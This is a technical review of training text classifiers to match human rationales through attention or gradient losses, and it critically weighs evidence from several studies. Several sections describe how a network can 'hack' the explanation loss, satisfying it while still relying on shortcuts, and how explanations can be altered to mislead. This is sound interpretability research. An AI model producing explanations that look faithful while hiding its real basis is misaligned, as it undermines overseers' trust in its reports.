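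### Penalising the wrong features

An explanation loss can also work in the opposite direction, by discouraging the use of features that people have marked as irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this with input gradients, without multiplying them by the input. Apart from a standard penalty on large network weights, their loss is:

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^{2}$$

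Here *n* runs over the training examples, *k* over the labels and *d* over the input features. The first part is cross-entropy, in which *y* is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and *ŷ* is the predicted probability. In the second part, *A* is 1 where someone has marked a feature as irrelevant to that example and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is the squared gradient at the marked features, so it pushes those gradients towards zero.

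In a classifier with two labels that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability *p*, the gradient inside the brackets is (1 − 2*p*)*w* for a feature with weight *w*. If the feature "movie" has a weight of 2, and *p* is 0.9, the gradient is −1.6 and its square is 2.56. Lowering the weight to 0.5, with *p* unchanged, would reduce the penalty to 0.16. In this linear classifier, a weight of zero means that the prediction can't depend on "movie". In a network with non-linear layers, a zero gradient guarantees only that tiny changes to the feature have no effect on the prediction for that example.

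Training with this loss requires second derivatives, because the penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, and the program has to differentiate it again with respect to the network's weights.

Ross and colleagues considered making gradients large at relevant features instead, but rejected the idea. When an input is far from the boundary between two labels, even a relevant feature should have a small gradient. They also could not know in advance how large the gradient at a relevant feature should be.

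They tested the penalty on small networks with two hidden layers, using data with planted decoys. In one test, they added a small grey square to a corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy in training but only 55 per cent in the test, compared with 96 per cent for the same network on images without squares. Penalising the gradients at the squares restored test accuracy to the level reached on images without them.

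For a second test, they joined measurements of iris flowers to medical records from a breast cancer dataset, so that either source could predict the label. Without the penalty, accuracy averaged 92 per cent and fell to 81 per cent when they removed the four iris features from the test data. When they applied the penalty to those features, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the features were removed.

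Ross and colleagues altered or removed the decoy and measured the effect on accuracy, which showed that the networks had stopped depending on it. This is stronger evidence than a change in attribution scores. However, they knew exactly where the decoy was in every example. In another experiment, with tiny pictures that either of two colour rules could classify, they had to annotate about 1,000 pictures to make the network change rules. Including annotated pictures in every training batch cut this to 50.

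### What an unmarked word means

Unlike this penalty, a loss that draws attention towards marked words also constrains the unmarked ones. In Ross and colleagues' formula, a zero in *A* has no effect, so the network may use an unmarked feature or not. An attention target such as (0, 1, 0, 0) tells the classifier to ignore every unmarked word. Since annotators often leave out relevant words, this can penalise a classifier for using good evidence.

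Attention weights add up to one, so raising them on the marked words lowers them on the others. Penalising attention on unmarked words therefore has the same effect as rewarding attention on marked ones. Gradients have no fixed total, so a network can lower its gradient at one feature without raising it at another. Raising the gradient at "hate" wouldn't by itself make the prediction less sensitive to "movie".

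Both kinds of loss depend on the assumption, stated by Ross and colleagues, that constraining the explanations should change the model's underlying behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. *Interpretations are useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) likewise assumes that the explanation method is truthful. Neither loss enforces this assumption, because the optimiser can make any change to the network that lowers the loss.

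### Identity terms and groups of words

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, applied the idea to a classifier for toxic comments, trained on Wikipedia discussion pages. Without the added loss, the classifier gave "I am gay" a 91.5 per cent probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5 per cent. Integrated gradients attributed most of the first score to the word "gay". The classifier had learned to associate such words with toxicity because they often appeared in abusive comments.

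Their explanation loss adds up squared differences between attributions and chosen target values:

$$L_{\text{expl}} = \sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2$$

For words on a list of identity terms, the target *t* was 0. Other words had no target and contributed nothing to the explanation loss. Liu and Avci chose integrated gradients because it had a theoretical justification, had worked well on text, and was differentiable with respect to the network's weights. It slowed training, although they also called it lightweight. Training took 30 minutes instead of one with 50 steps between the baseline and the real input, and six minutes with ten steps. To save further computation and preserve the mathematical properties of integrated gradients, they also stopped the explanation loss from directly changing the word vectors.

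After training, the probabilities for the two sentences were 14.1 and 14.4 per cent. Liu and Avci then tested the classifier on artificial sentences that differed only in their identity term. For each term they took the difference between its rate of false alarms and the overall rate, and added up these differences. The total fell from 2.77 to 0.01, and the same measure for missed toxic comments fell from 3.51 to 0.11. Overall accuracy on the Wikipedia comments rose from 95.5 to 95.8 per cent. Replacing every identity term with one shared token reduced both totals to zero, but lowered accuracy to 93.9 per cent.

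Swapping a word and observing the prediction tests reliance, so this is good evidence that the classifier depended less on the listed terms. The classifier was a convolutional network, which detects short word patterns, not a transformer. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their method teaches the classifier to disregard an identity term even where someone uses it as an insult.

In a second experiment, they set a target of 1 for words on a list of toxic terms, to raise the attributions instead of lowering them. With 5 per cent of the training data, the average attribution for "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462. Accuracy improved clearly only when training data was scarce, since with more data the ordinary classifier learned to use these words anyway. The loss directly rewards a higher attribution for "moron", so the increase alone is much weaker evidence than the results from swapping identity terms.

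Lists like these replace the annotation of individual texts. Joshi and colleagues call them task-level rationales, because one list covers the whole task. They take little work to make, but they can't account for context, such as when a toxic word appears in a quotation or "bad" appears in "not bad".

Rieger and colleagues address part of this problem by penalising scores from contextual decomposition, an attribution method that can score interactions between features as well as single features. For example, it can give the phrase "not bad" a score that neither word has separately. Their explanation loss compares these scores with values that a user supplies, and λ sets its weight as before. The user doesn't have to supply a value for every feature or combination. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021), a later summary, describes explanations written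 for each example as the simplest case. The approach also works with any other attribution method whose scores are differentiable.

### Which heads and layers?

Someone who guides training with attention must also decide which of BERT's 144 heads the loss should cover. Researchers usually use the weights at the CLS position because they expect these to change most when BERT learns a particular task. Ferreira and colleagues and Herrewijnen and colleagues both average the heads in the last layer. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that Stacey and colleagues (2022) tried various subsets of heads and improved accuracy most by supervising three. Herrewijnen and colleagues also tested the average of the top three heads and, separately, rollout, but neither changed their results significantly.

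Averaging lets individual heads differ from the target, by an amount that depends on the target's value. If the target for "hate" is 1, all 12 heads must assign it a weight of 1 to match, because no weight can exceed 1. If the target is 0.475, six heads could assign "hate" a weight of 0.95 and the other six a weight of 0. The average would match the target exactly, but half the heads would take no information from that position.

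A loss on only the last layer's attention also leaves the model free to use unmarked words, because it doesn't penalise their use in the 11 layers below.

### Why λ needs tuning

The explanation loss can be thousands or even a million times smaller than the classification loss. Herrewijnen and colleagues measured several versions of it on a BERT model before training. On film reviews, the mean absolute error was 0.00072 and the mean squared error was 0.0000008, while a classifier that guesses between two labels has a cross-entropy of 0.69. With λ at 1, the mean squared error would be about a millionth of the total loss, so lowering it would barely reduce the total. The error is this small partly because long texts spread attention over more tokens, which makes each difference tiny. On the much shorter SST snippets, the mean squared error was 25 times larger.

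The explanation loss also depends on the attribution method. After joint training with λ set to 1, Ferreira and colleagues measured a loss of 0.040 for top-layer attention and 0.432 for input times gradient. The target for input times gradient keeps the original ones and zeros.

Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore rescaled the explanation loss to match the initial classification loss before searching for λ between 0.1 and 100. Even so, the best λ for mean squared error on film reviews fell from 61.4 with 100 training reviews to 0.1 with all 1,472. Each search had only 20 trials and also tuned the learning rate, so some of this variation is probably noise.

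Values of λ can't be compared across papers to judge how strongly the researchers guided their models. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 for most experiments, and Liu and Avci used a million for the identity terms. Ferreira and colleagues tried 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 and chose 1.0 for all three guided methods.

Choosing λ by classification performance can also defeat its purpose. Ferreira and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest classification loss on SST data, and Herrewijnen and colleagues chose those with the best classification score on their own data. Ross and colleagues warn that such measures are a poor guide when the validation data, which researchers use to compare settings, contains the same shortcut as the training data. A classifier that uses the shortcut will do well on that data, so researchers may choose a λ too small to discourage it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising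 λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal, and *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) repeats this advice. In Ross and colleagues' digit experiment, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a λ that was far too large made the classification loss negligible and left the network performing at chance.

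## What gains were reported, and why were they credited to the marked words?

The main gain researchers report from explanation regularisation is higher accuracy on unfamiliar text. On text from the same source as the training data, the added loss usually has little effect on accuracy. Some researchers also report good results from very few annotations, or less bias in hate speech detection.

### Accuracy on text from other sources

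The broadest favourable evidence comes from Joshi and colleagues. They trained BigBird, a transformer for long texts, on SST snippets and tested it on Amazon, Yelp and full-length film reviews. They also trained it on e-SNLI and tested it on an unfamiliar dataset, MNLI, for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. They applied the loss to attributions from input times gradient, last-layer attention or UNIREX, an attribution method that is itself a trained model. The table gives their results with mean absolute error as the scoring function, averaged over three runs. The sentiment figures are accuracies and the inference figures are F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms.

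| Guided method | SST (same source) | Amazon | Yelp | Film reviews | e-SNLI (same source) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input times gradient | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Last-layer attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| UNIREX | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |

Joshi and colleagues report that many versions did significantly better than the labels-only classifier on unfamiliar data, and give input times gradient with mean absolute error as an example. Their published figures make this less certain. The labels-only classifier's scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points on film reviews, compared with 1.3 for the example. They describe a one-sided Welch's t-test with a threshold of 0.05. Applied to their means and standard deviations, with three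 runs each, this test gives p-values of about 0.08 to 0.15 for the example on the four unfamiliar datasets. No version meets the threshold on the sentiment data, but some do on MNLI, including input times gradient with order loss, which raised F1 to 55.3. Average scores mostly improved with input times gradient and attention, but part of the benefit may be that the added loss prevents an occasional bad run.

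Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, in which people edit a test text slightly to change its correct label, for example by turning "I hate this movie" into "I love this movie". A classifier is consistent on a text if it labels the original and every edited copy correctly. On film reviews from IMDb, consistency rose from 73.9 to 81.5 per cent for the same example version. A classifier that used only the word "movie" would fail this test, so consistency comes closer to testing reliance than accuracy does. However, accuracy on the unedited reviews also rose, from 88.4 to 91.1 per cent, and that alone would explain some of the gain in consistency. On a contrast set for inference, consistency rose only from 16.8 to 17.5 per cent.

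They also ran tests that other researchers had built from short template sentences, and the results were mixed. When an edit turned a negative sentence positive, the labels-only classifier failed 60 per cent of the time and the example version 37 per cent. When an edit turned a positive sentence negative and added distracting text, they failed 32 and 35 per cent of the time, respectively.

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, reported smaller gains but measured them much more reliably, averaging over 25 runs. They trained BERT on 550,152 sentence pairs for which annotators had highlighted words and explained the label in a sentence. For the pair "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the annotator explained that a dog can't be sleeping while he swims, which picks out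 "dog", "swims" and "sleeping". The explanation loss guided the attention from CLS in three heads of the last layer.

As a control, they also shuffled the target values among the tokens of each sentence. The classifier still had an attention target to match, but the target no longer indicated which words mattered.

| Test data | Labels only | Human rationales | Shuffled rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
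| SNLI (same source) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| MNLI (average of two sets) | 72.4 | 73.3 | 71.4 |
| HANS | 56.8 | 58.4 | not reported |
| ANLI | 31.8 | 31.4 | not reported |

SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test pairs that a model gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis. HANS contains pairs on which common grammatical rules of thumb fail. The gain on HANS was no longer significant after a correction for the number of datasets tested. The loss didn't help on ANLI, which people wrote to be difficult for models, and it improved a stronger network, DeBERTa, by only 0.1 points on SNLI.

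The shuffled control is the best evidence in these studies that the choice of words matters. If any attention target could help by restraining the network, the shuffled one should have helped too, but it lowered accuracy. The gain also doesn't seem to come simply from attending to both sentences. BERT gave the premise very little attention before the added training, but Stacey and colleagues shuffled each sentence separately, so the premise kept its share of the target, and accuracy still fell. The marks therefore contained useful information. The control doesn't show how the network used that information, or whether its predictions came to depend on the marked words.

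### How much annotation did the gains need?

Pruthi and colleagues (2020) had already obtained gains with small training sets. According to Stacey and colleagues, Pruthi's team used explanations from a teacher model to train student models on sentiment analysis and question answering, with up to 1,200 examples for one task and 2,500 for the other. Guiding attention worked better than the other methods they tried for using explanations, and explanations helped more when there were fewer examples. They guided the average attention across all heads and didn't test on data from other sources.

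Stacey and colleagues adapted the method to their own much larger dataset. The adapted method raised accuracy by 0.22 points on SNLI and 0.87 points on MNLI, where it did about as well as guiding three selected attention heads.

In one of several attempts to reduce annotation work, Joshi and colleagues replaced the rationales for individual snippets with a general list of about 170,000 words and phrases that carry sentiment. The list worked about as well on unfamiliar reviews, with 95.8 per cent accuracy on film reviews compared with 95.5 for individual rationales, but it did worse on the template sentences.

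They also supplied rationales for only some of the snippets. On film reviews, accuracy was 92.4 per cent with a random 5 per cent of snippets annotated, 86.2 per cent with 15 per cent annotated, and 89.8 per cent with half annotated, which is no better than with no rationales. It is hard to see why ten times as many rationales should lower accuracy if the classifier was learning from them which words matter. When the snippets were chosen by their attribution scores, annotating 5 per cent gave 96.5 per cent accuracy, slightly better than annotating all of them.

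A timing experiment raises a similar doubt. Annotators took 110 seconds on average to mark the rationale for a snippet with a known label, and 141 seconds to label a new one. Starting from 1,000 labelled snippets, Joshi and colleagues estimated that half an hour of marking (16 rationales) helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling (615 new labels). They conclude that marking rationales is the better use of a small annotation budget. But 16 snippets can't contain many of the words that matter in reviews of restaurants and household products. The gain seems at least as likely to come from a general effect of the added loss, or from chance variation over a few runs, as from better knowledge of words.

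### Bias in hate speech detection

Classifiers for hateful posts often treat the mere mention of a group as evidence of hate, as did the toxic-comment classifier that Liu and Avci corrected. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) published posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal, along with the group each post targets and the words annotators gave as their reason. They also trained classifiers to attend to these words, using the average of the annotators' marks as the target for attention.

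*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the results alongside its own. Higher is better on all three bias scores, which measure how well a classifier separates toxic posts from normal ones. The subgroup score uses only posts that mention a group. The false-alarm score uses normal posts that mention a group and toxic posts that don't, and the missed-hate score uses toxic posts that mention a group and normal posts that don't.

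| BERT on HateXplain | Labels only | With explanation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.698 |
| Subgroup score | 0.762 | 0.807 |
| False-alarm score | 0.709 | 0.745 |
| Missed-hate score | 0.757 | 0.763 |
| Agreement of attention with rationales (token F1) | 0.497 | 0.411 |
| Agreement of LIME with rationales (token F1) | 0.468 | 0.452 |

Token F1 measures how well the highest-scoring words match the marked ones. LIME, like SHAP, is a perturbation method, and the loss didn't train the model on its scores. The classifier became less biased while its attention agreed less with the human marks, so closer agreement can't explain the improvement in this case.

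The results for a recurrent network fit the usual account better. Its bias scores also improved, and its attention's agreement with the marked words rose from 0.369 to 0.506. LIME's agreement rose only from 0.386 to 0.407, so most of the improvement in agreement was in the attention scores, which the loss had trained.

Joshi and colleagues found that explanation regularisation can either reduce or increase bias. They trained a classifier on posts from a white supremacist forum, marking words for social groups as unimportant and all other words as important. They measured bias with the same kind of false-alarm total as Liu and Avci, where lower is better. The total was 1.11 without the explanation loss. Order loss reduced it to 0.56, but the other four scoring functions raised it to between 1.39 and 2.18.

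### A recent supervised attention model

Eilertsen and colleagues trained their own version of BERT on the HateXplain posts. Their explanation loss guided only one of the 144 attention heads, in a layer below the top, and applied only to posts labelled offensive or hateful. They varied the weight of the loss, here λ, from 0 to 100:

| λ | Correlation of attention with rationales | Token F1 | Classification F1 | Subgroup score |
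|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.084 | 0.122 | 0.671 | 0.717 |
| 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.540 | 0.670 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.712 |
| 100 | 0.649 | 0.678 | 0.694 | 0.716 |

Even the smallest weight moved the head's attention most of the way to the marked words, but the classification score stayed about the same. It varied between 0.669 and 0.694 across all 11 weights tested, with no steady trend. On a Portuguese dataset, the correlation rose from −0.385 to 0.757, while the classification score went from 0.903 to 0.905.

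Eilertsen and colleagues present this stability as an advantage, since the explanations improve without reducing accuracy. They also guided each of the 12 heads in the layer separately and found almost the same agreement every time (token F1 of 0.648 to 0.657), which they describe as robustness. Both results would also be expected if a single head's attention had little influence on the label.

One example is a hateful post that compares refugees to rabid foxes. The unguided classifier gave "hate speech" a probability of 7 per cent. The guided classifier attended to the metaphor, as the annotators had, and gave "hate speech" 39 per cent. But it gave "offensive" 60 per cent, so both classifiers chose the wrong label.

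In the main comparison, with λ at 10, the missed-hate score was 0.835. Eilertsen and colleagues compare this with 0.763 for the HateXplain version of BERT and conclude that the rationales helped the model recognise hate against protected groups. But their own classifier scored 0.817 without guidance from the rationales (λ at 0), so most of the difference comes from something else in how the two teams trained or tested their models. This is also true of the subgroup score, where their guided model did worse than the HateXplain version (0.714 compared with 0.807) but about as well as their unguided one.

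They also attribute some of the model's errors to wrong labels in the dataset. Two researchers reviewed the posts the model had misclassified and judged 335 of them problematic. Without these posts, the classification score rose from 0.682 to 0.796. This increase is weak evidence that the rationales helped, because removing only misclassified posts always raises a model's score.

### The argument from gains to reliance

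The case for explanation regularisation combines two observations with two inferences:

1. After training, the attribution scores agree better with the human rationales.
2. The classifier is more accurate on out-of-domain data.
3. Therefore its predictions depend more on the marked words than they did before.
4. This greater dependence explains why it is more accurate on out-of-domain data.

Joshi and colleagues describe the inferred part as a hope, namely that the loss encourages the model to solve the task as people do. Stacey and colleagues are more confident. They conclude that their model attends to the words people consider important and that this makes it more robust. The studies measured different parts of the argument:

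| Study | What the loss trained | What measured agreement | Out-of-domain accuracy | Test of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | input times gradient, last-layer attention or UNIREX | none; the tests cover task performance | measured | indirect, through contrast sets |
| Stacey and colleagues | three attention heads | the same three heads | measured | none |
| Mathew and colleagues | attention | the same attention, and LIME | none | deletion of top-scoring words |
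| Eilertsen and colleagues | one attention head | the same head | none | deletion of top-scoring words, guided model only |

Of these, only Stacey and colleagues measured both agreement and out-of-domain accuracy, and they measured agreement on the heads they had trained. They used the attention weights to predict which words the annotators had highlighted. On a scale from 0 to 100, the F1 score rose from 0.03 to 56.9 for the premise and from 49.8 to 69.1 for the hypothesis. The loss directly rewards such an increase, so it confirms that the optimisation worked. The increase would look the same whether or not the model's predictions had come to depend on those words.

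Stacey and colleagues found one effect of the loss outside the heads they trained. In the layer below, the share of attention from CLS to the premise and the separator after it rose from 31.1 to 54.8 per cent. However, this figure covers the whole premise rather than the marked words, and it measures attention, not how much the model relies on those words.

More agreement often doesn't bring more accuracy, though it generally should if greater reliance on the marked words explained the gains and agreement were a good sign of that reliance. When Stacey and colleagues guided all 12 heads instead of three, CLS attended even more to nouns, which make up much of what annotators highlight, but accuracy was lower. In HateXplain, BERT improved while agreement fell. In Eilertsen and colleagues' experiment, agreement rose steeply while classification performance hardly changed.

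These cases don't refute the argument. For example, a classifier might already use the marked words before training, so that higher attention to them makes little difference. The inference also offers a simple explanation for the shuffled control result, that accuracy rose only when the target indicated relevant words. But none of these studies showed that dependence on the marked words had increased. Ferreira and colleagues later tested whether it had, using attribution methods that the loss had not trained.

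### What deleting the highlighted words can show

Comprehensiveness seems to supply the missing measurement. It is the fall in the predicted probability when the highest-scoring words are deleted. Eilertsen and colleagues report 0.417 for their guided model. About 94 per cent of the words its attention highlighted were in the human rationale, so the deletions removed mostly marked words. The fall is therefore reasonable evidence that the guided model depends on marked words, although part of it may come from the broken sentences that deletion leaves.

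The score can't show that the training created or increased this dependence, which would require a comparison with an unguided model on the same deletions:

| | Delete the words the guided head highlights | Delete the words the unguided attention highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Guided model | 0.417 | not reported |
| Unguided model | not reported | 0.447 (BERT in HateXplain) |

The two available numbers come from different models and from deleting different words, so the difference between them can't be attributed to either change. Suppose a hateful post contains a slur, and the unguided model relies on it but attends mostly to punctuation. Deleting the punctuation would barely affect the prediction, so comprehensiveness would be low. Training might then move the attention to the slur without changing how much the model relies on it, and comprehensiveness would rise sharply. Only deleting the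 slur from both models' inputs would show that this reliance hadn't changed.

Eilertsen and colleagues describe their explanations as more faithful, but their guided model scored slightly below the ordinary BERT in the table on comprehensiveness. It did better on sufficiency, scoring −0.013 compared with 0.057 (lower is better). The negative score means the model was slightly more confident when it saw only the highlighted words. On the Portuguese data, comprehensiveness was 0.454 for the guided attention, compared with 0.909 for LIME applied to an unguided version of the same network. These figures come from different teams, and LIME has an advantage because it chooses words by their effect on the prediction. Even so, the gap suggests a single guided head can match human marks closely and still miss many of the words that matter most to the classifier.

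## How can a model satisfy the loss without relying on the words?

An attention weight applies to a position in the text. By the top layer, the vector at that position no longer represents a single word, because each of the eleven earlier layers has mixed in content from other positions. If the vector at "hate" has picked up information from elsewhere in the review, a classifier can attend only to that position, fully satisfy an explanation loss on top-layer attention, and still base its label on another word.

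*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured this mixing in BERT, using gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vector at each position. A token's contribution to its own position falls with every layer, and most of what replaces it comes from nearby words. But the token's own contribution usually remains the largest, so the vector at "hate" would normally contain more of "hate" than of any other word. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) used a scale on which 0 means that one input token determines a position's vector and 1 means that all tokens influence it equally. The transformers it tested averaged 0.73 on SST snippets and 0.76 on longer film reviews.

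### A two-layer example

Take a review that consists of "hate" and "!", and suppose that in the training data only unhappy reviewers use exclamation marks. "Hate" is the human rationale and "!" is a shortcut. The classifier has two layers with one attention head each:

| Layer | Position | Attention to CLS | Attention to "hate" | Attention to "!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CLS | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | "hate" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
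| 2 | CLS | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In layer 1, the "hate" position puts nine tenths of its attention on "!". In layer 2, CLS puts all of its attention on the "hate" position. Top-layer attention therefore gives "hate" a score of 1, which matches the target, so the explanation loss is zero.

To find out which tokens the attention leads back to, multiply the weights along each route and add up the routes. Ferrando and colleagues write out this sum for a two-layer case. With *c* for CLS, *h* for "hate" and *e* for the exclamation mark, the score of a token *t* is:

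$$A^{(2)}_{c,c}\,A^{(1)}_{c,t} + A^{(2)}_{c,h}\,A^{(1)}_{h,t} + A^{(2)}_{c,e}\,A^{(1)}_{e,t}$$

Only the middle term counts here, because CLS attends to nothing but the "hate" position in layer 2. The score is 1 × 0.9 for "!" and 1 × 0.1 for "hate". Attention rollout uses the same sum with its adjusted weights, which are half attention and half residual connection. That changes the result considerably:

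| Method | CLS | "hate" | "!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both layers multiplied | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Rollout | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.225 |

### Why the last two results differ

Multiplying the raw weights treats each layer as if it replaced the old vectors with the new mixture. A transformer adds the mixture to the old vector instead. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* derives the halves from this addition. If the new vectors are the old ones plus *A* times the old ones, the combined weights are *A* + *I*, and dividing by two makes each row add up to one again. In the example, half of the final CLS vector is therefore what CLS contained at the start. The "hate" position also keeps half of its own content in layer 1 and gets back another 0.05 through attention, so it is 55 per cent "hate" and 45 per cent "!". CLS takes half of that mixture. (In models like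 BERT, the equal split probably overstates how much the positions mix.)

The shortcut can also pass through the residual connection, which the raw product leaves out. Suppose that in layer 1 CLS attends to "!" and the "hate" position attends only to itself, while layer 2 stays as before. The raw product now gives "hate" 1 and "!" 0. Rollout gives "hate" 0.5, "!" 0.25 and CLS 0.25, because the residual connection carries forward what CLS took from "!" in layer 1. Top-layer attention has not changed, so the loss is still zero. A real classifier has 11 layers before the only one that the loss covers, and CLS can collect a shortcut this way in any of them.

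So rollout describes the network's design better than the raw product does, but in the first arrangement it also ranks "hate" above "!", which would give it a plausibility AUC of 100 per cent on these two words. The label may still not depend on "hate". Suppose the final CLS vector represents the two words as separate numbers, 0.275 for "hate" and 0.225 for "!", and the output layer multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 20. The score for "negative" is then 4.5, all of it from "!", and removing the "hate" content would not change it.

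### What a loss on rollout adds

Ferreira and colleagues use gradients to explain why a global method should restrict a classifier more strongly. Write the rollout scores at layer *l* as a function ρ of the position vectors *h* at two neighbouring layers and of the scores at the layer below:

$$a_l = \rho(h_l,\, h_{l-1};\, a_{l-1})$$

If θ stands for the network's weights, the chain rule splits the gradient into three terms:

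$$\frac{\partial a_l}{\partial\theta} = \frac{\partial\rho}{\partial h_l}\frac{\partial h_l}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial\rho}{\partial h_{l-1}}\frac{\partial h_{l-1}}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial\rho}{\partial a_{l-1}}\frac{\partial a_{l-1}}{\partial\theta}$$

The first two terms also exist for top-layer attention and account for its indirect effect on the lower layers. Only rollout has the third term, which contains the gradient of the scores one layer down. That gradient contains the gradient of the scores below it, and so on to the input, so the loss acts on the attention weights of every layer.

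In the two-layer example, let *x* be the layer-1 weight from "hate" to "!". The top-layer score doesn't depend on *x*, so as long as CLS keeps attending to "hate" in layer 2, the loss is zero whatever *x* is. The rollout score of "!" is 0.25*x*. Lowering *x* from 0.9 to 0.1 would cut that score from 0.225 to 0.025 and raise the score of "hate" from 0.275 to 0.475, so the change would reduce a loss on rollout.

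Further changes also lower the rollout loss. Even with *x* at zero, "hate" would have a rollout score of only 0.5, and CLS would have to attend to "hate" in layer 1 as well to raise that to 0.75, the maximum for two layers. The mean absolute error, counting CLS, would then be 0.17, compared with 0.48 in the original arrangement. A loss on top-layer attention reaches zero when one row of weights changes in one layer, whereas the rollout loss reaches its minimum only when both layers take their content from "hate".

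Ferreira and colleagues say only that this difference "seems to indicate" a stronger restriction. Their caution is appropriate because the argument shows which weights the loss acts on directly but doesn't show how the classifier responds. Rollout omits the value vectors, so a network can compensate for a low attention weight on "!" with a longer value vector. The feed-forward networks and the output layer can also amplify a small contribution. The network could therefore still satisfy the loss without relying on "hate", but it would have to make such adjustments while the loss was changing attention in all its layers, which is harder than redirecting the top layer.

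### How ordinary training can end up here

This outcome can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose a classifier has already learned to use "!", and its classification loss is low because "!" predicts the label well. Its top-layer attention is spread over the text, so the explanation loss is high. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower the sum of the two losses. Moving the top layer's attention to the "hate" position immediately lowers the explanation loss. If information from "!" has already reached that position, or has reached CLS in an earlier layer, the predicted label stays correct and the classification loss stays low. If the move does cut off some of that information, the classification loss favours weight changes that restore it through any layer that can carry it.

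Both losses end up low, and neither contains a term for mixing in the lower layers. They would also end up low if the classifier had switched to relying on "hate", so a developer can't tell from the losses whether it did. Ferreira and colleagues call lowering the explanation loss without this switch "hacking" it, and the plausibility scores they measured layer by layer are consistent with hacking.

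A penalty on mixing is possible. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) starts from the suspicion that networks lose the connection between a word and the vector at its position because no part of the training objective maintains it. One of its remedies, for recurrent networks, adds a loss of its own:

$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2$$

Here *e* is the vector of the word itself, *h* is the network's vector at that word's position, *T* is the number of words, and δ sets the weight of the penalty. In the example, if the vector at "hate" consisted mostly of information from "!", it would be far from the word vector of "hate", so the penalty would be large. But a classifier has to mix some information between words to interpret "not bad", and a strong penalty would presumably interfere with that. Standard explanation regularisation does not include this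 penalty.

Earlier experiments on recurrent networks suggest that networks redistribute information when training constrains their attention. Meister and colleagues compare two versions of a test in which researchers trained a model's attention to differ as much as possible from an existing model's. Accuracy fell sharply when the new model started with the existing model's weights, but not when it learned the task and the unusual attention together from scratch. Meister and colleagues infer that the models trained from scratch had placed the information at different positions. Explanation regularisation also trains the whole network at once, so it leaves the network free to do the same.

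Meister and colleagues' own experiments are less conclusive. They forced attention to concentrate on fewer positions, much as an explanation loss with few marked words does. On film reviews, the attention weights then agreed less with gradient-based measures of which inputs mattered. They suggest that forcing attention to concentrate may have dispersed information across positions. They also report that the inputs' influence on the prediction became more evenly spread, but their printed correlations are negative (−0.81 for the transformer on SST), which by their definition of the sparsity setting means that it became less evenly spread. The vectors inside their transformers were also slightly less mixed when attention was sparse. The drop in agreement is a reason to distrust concentrated attention as an explanation, but dispersal remains a guess about what caused the drop.

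### Different weights, same output

In long texts, attention can sometimes change without affecting a layer's output. Suppose the value vectors at three positions are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Putting all the attention on the middle position gives an output of 2, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. An explanation loss could therefore move the attention from the outer positions to the middle one without changing anything later in the network.

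Brunner and colleagues prove that, in general, different attention weights can produce the same output when a text has at least two more tokens than each value vector has numbers. In BERT, each head's value vectors have 64 numbers, so the proof covers texts of 66 tokens or more. That includes a typical film review but not a 25-token SST snippet. They also separate each set of weights into a part that affects the output and a part that cancels out. For texts of fewer than 64 tokens, the part that affects the output is identical to the full weights, and the correlation between the two falls as texts get longer.

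The proof treats the value vectors as fixed and works out which weights would produce the same output. A network's weights can't vary so freely, because it computes them from other vectors, called queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) accounts for this computation and finds that the freedom depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. Training with an explanation loss would also have to find one setting of the network that worked for thousands of texts at once. In practice, this freedom is probably a smaller loophole than mixing, and it can't explain results on short snippets.

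### Explanations that researchers altered on purpose

Three teams have shown that a model's explanations can change drastically while its predictions hardly change. The researchers set out to produce misleading explanations, so their results show only that this can happen.

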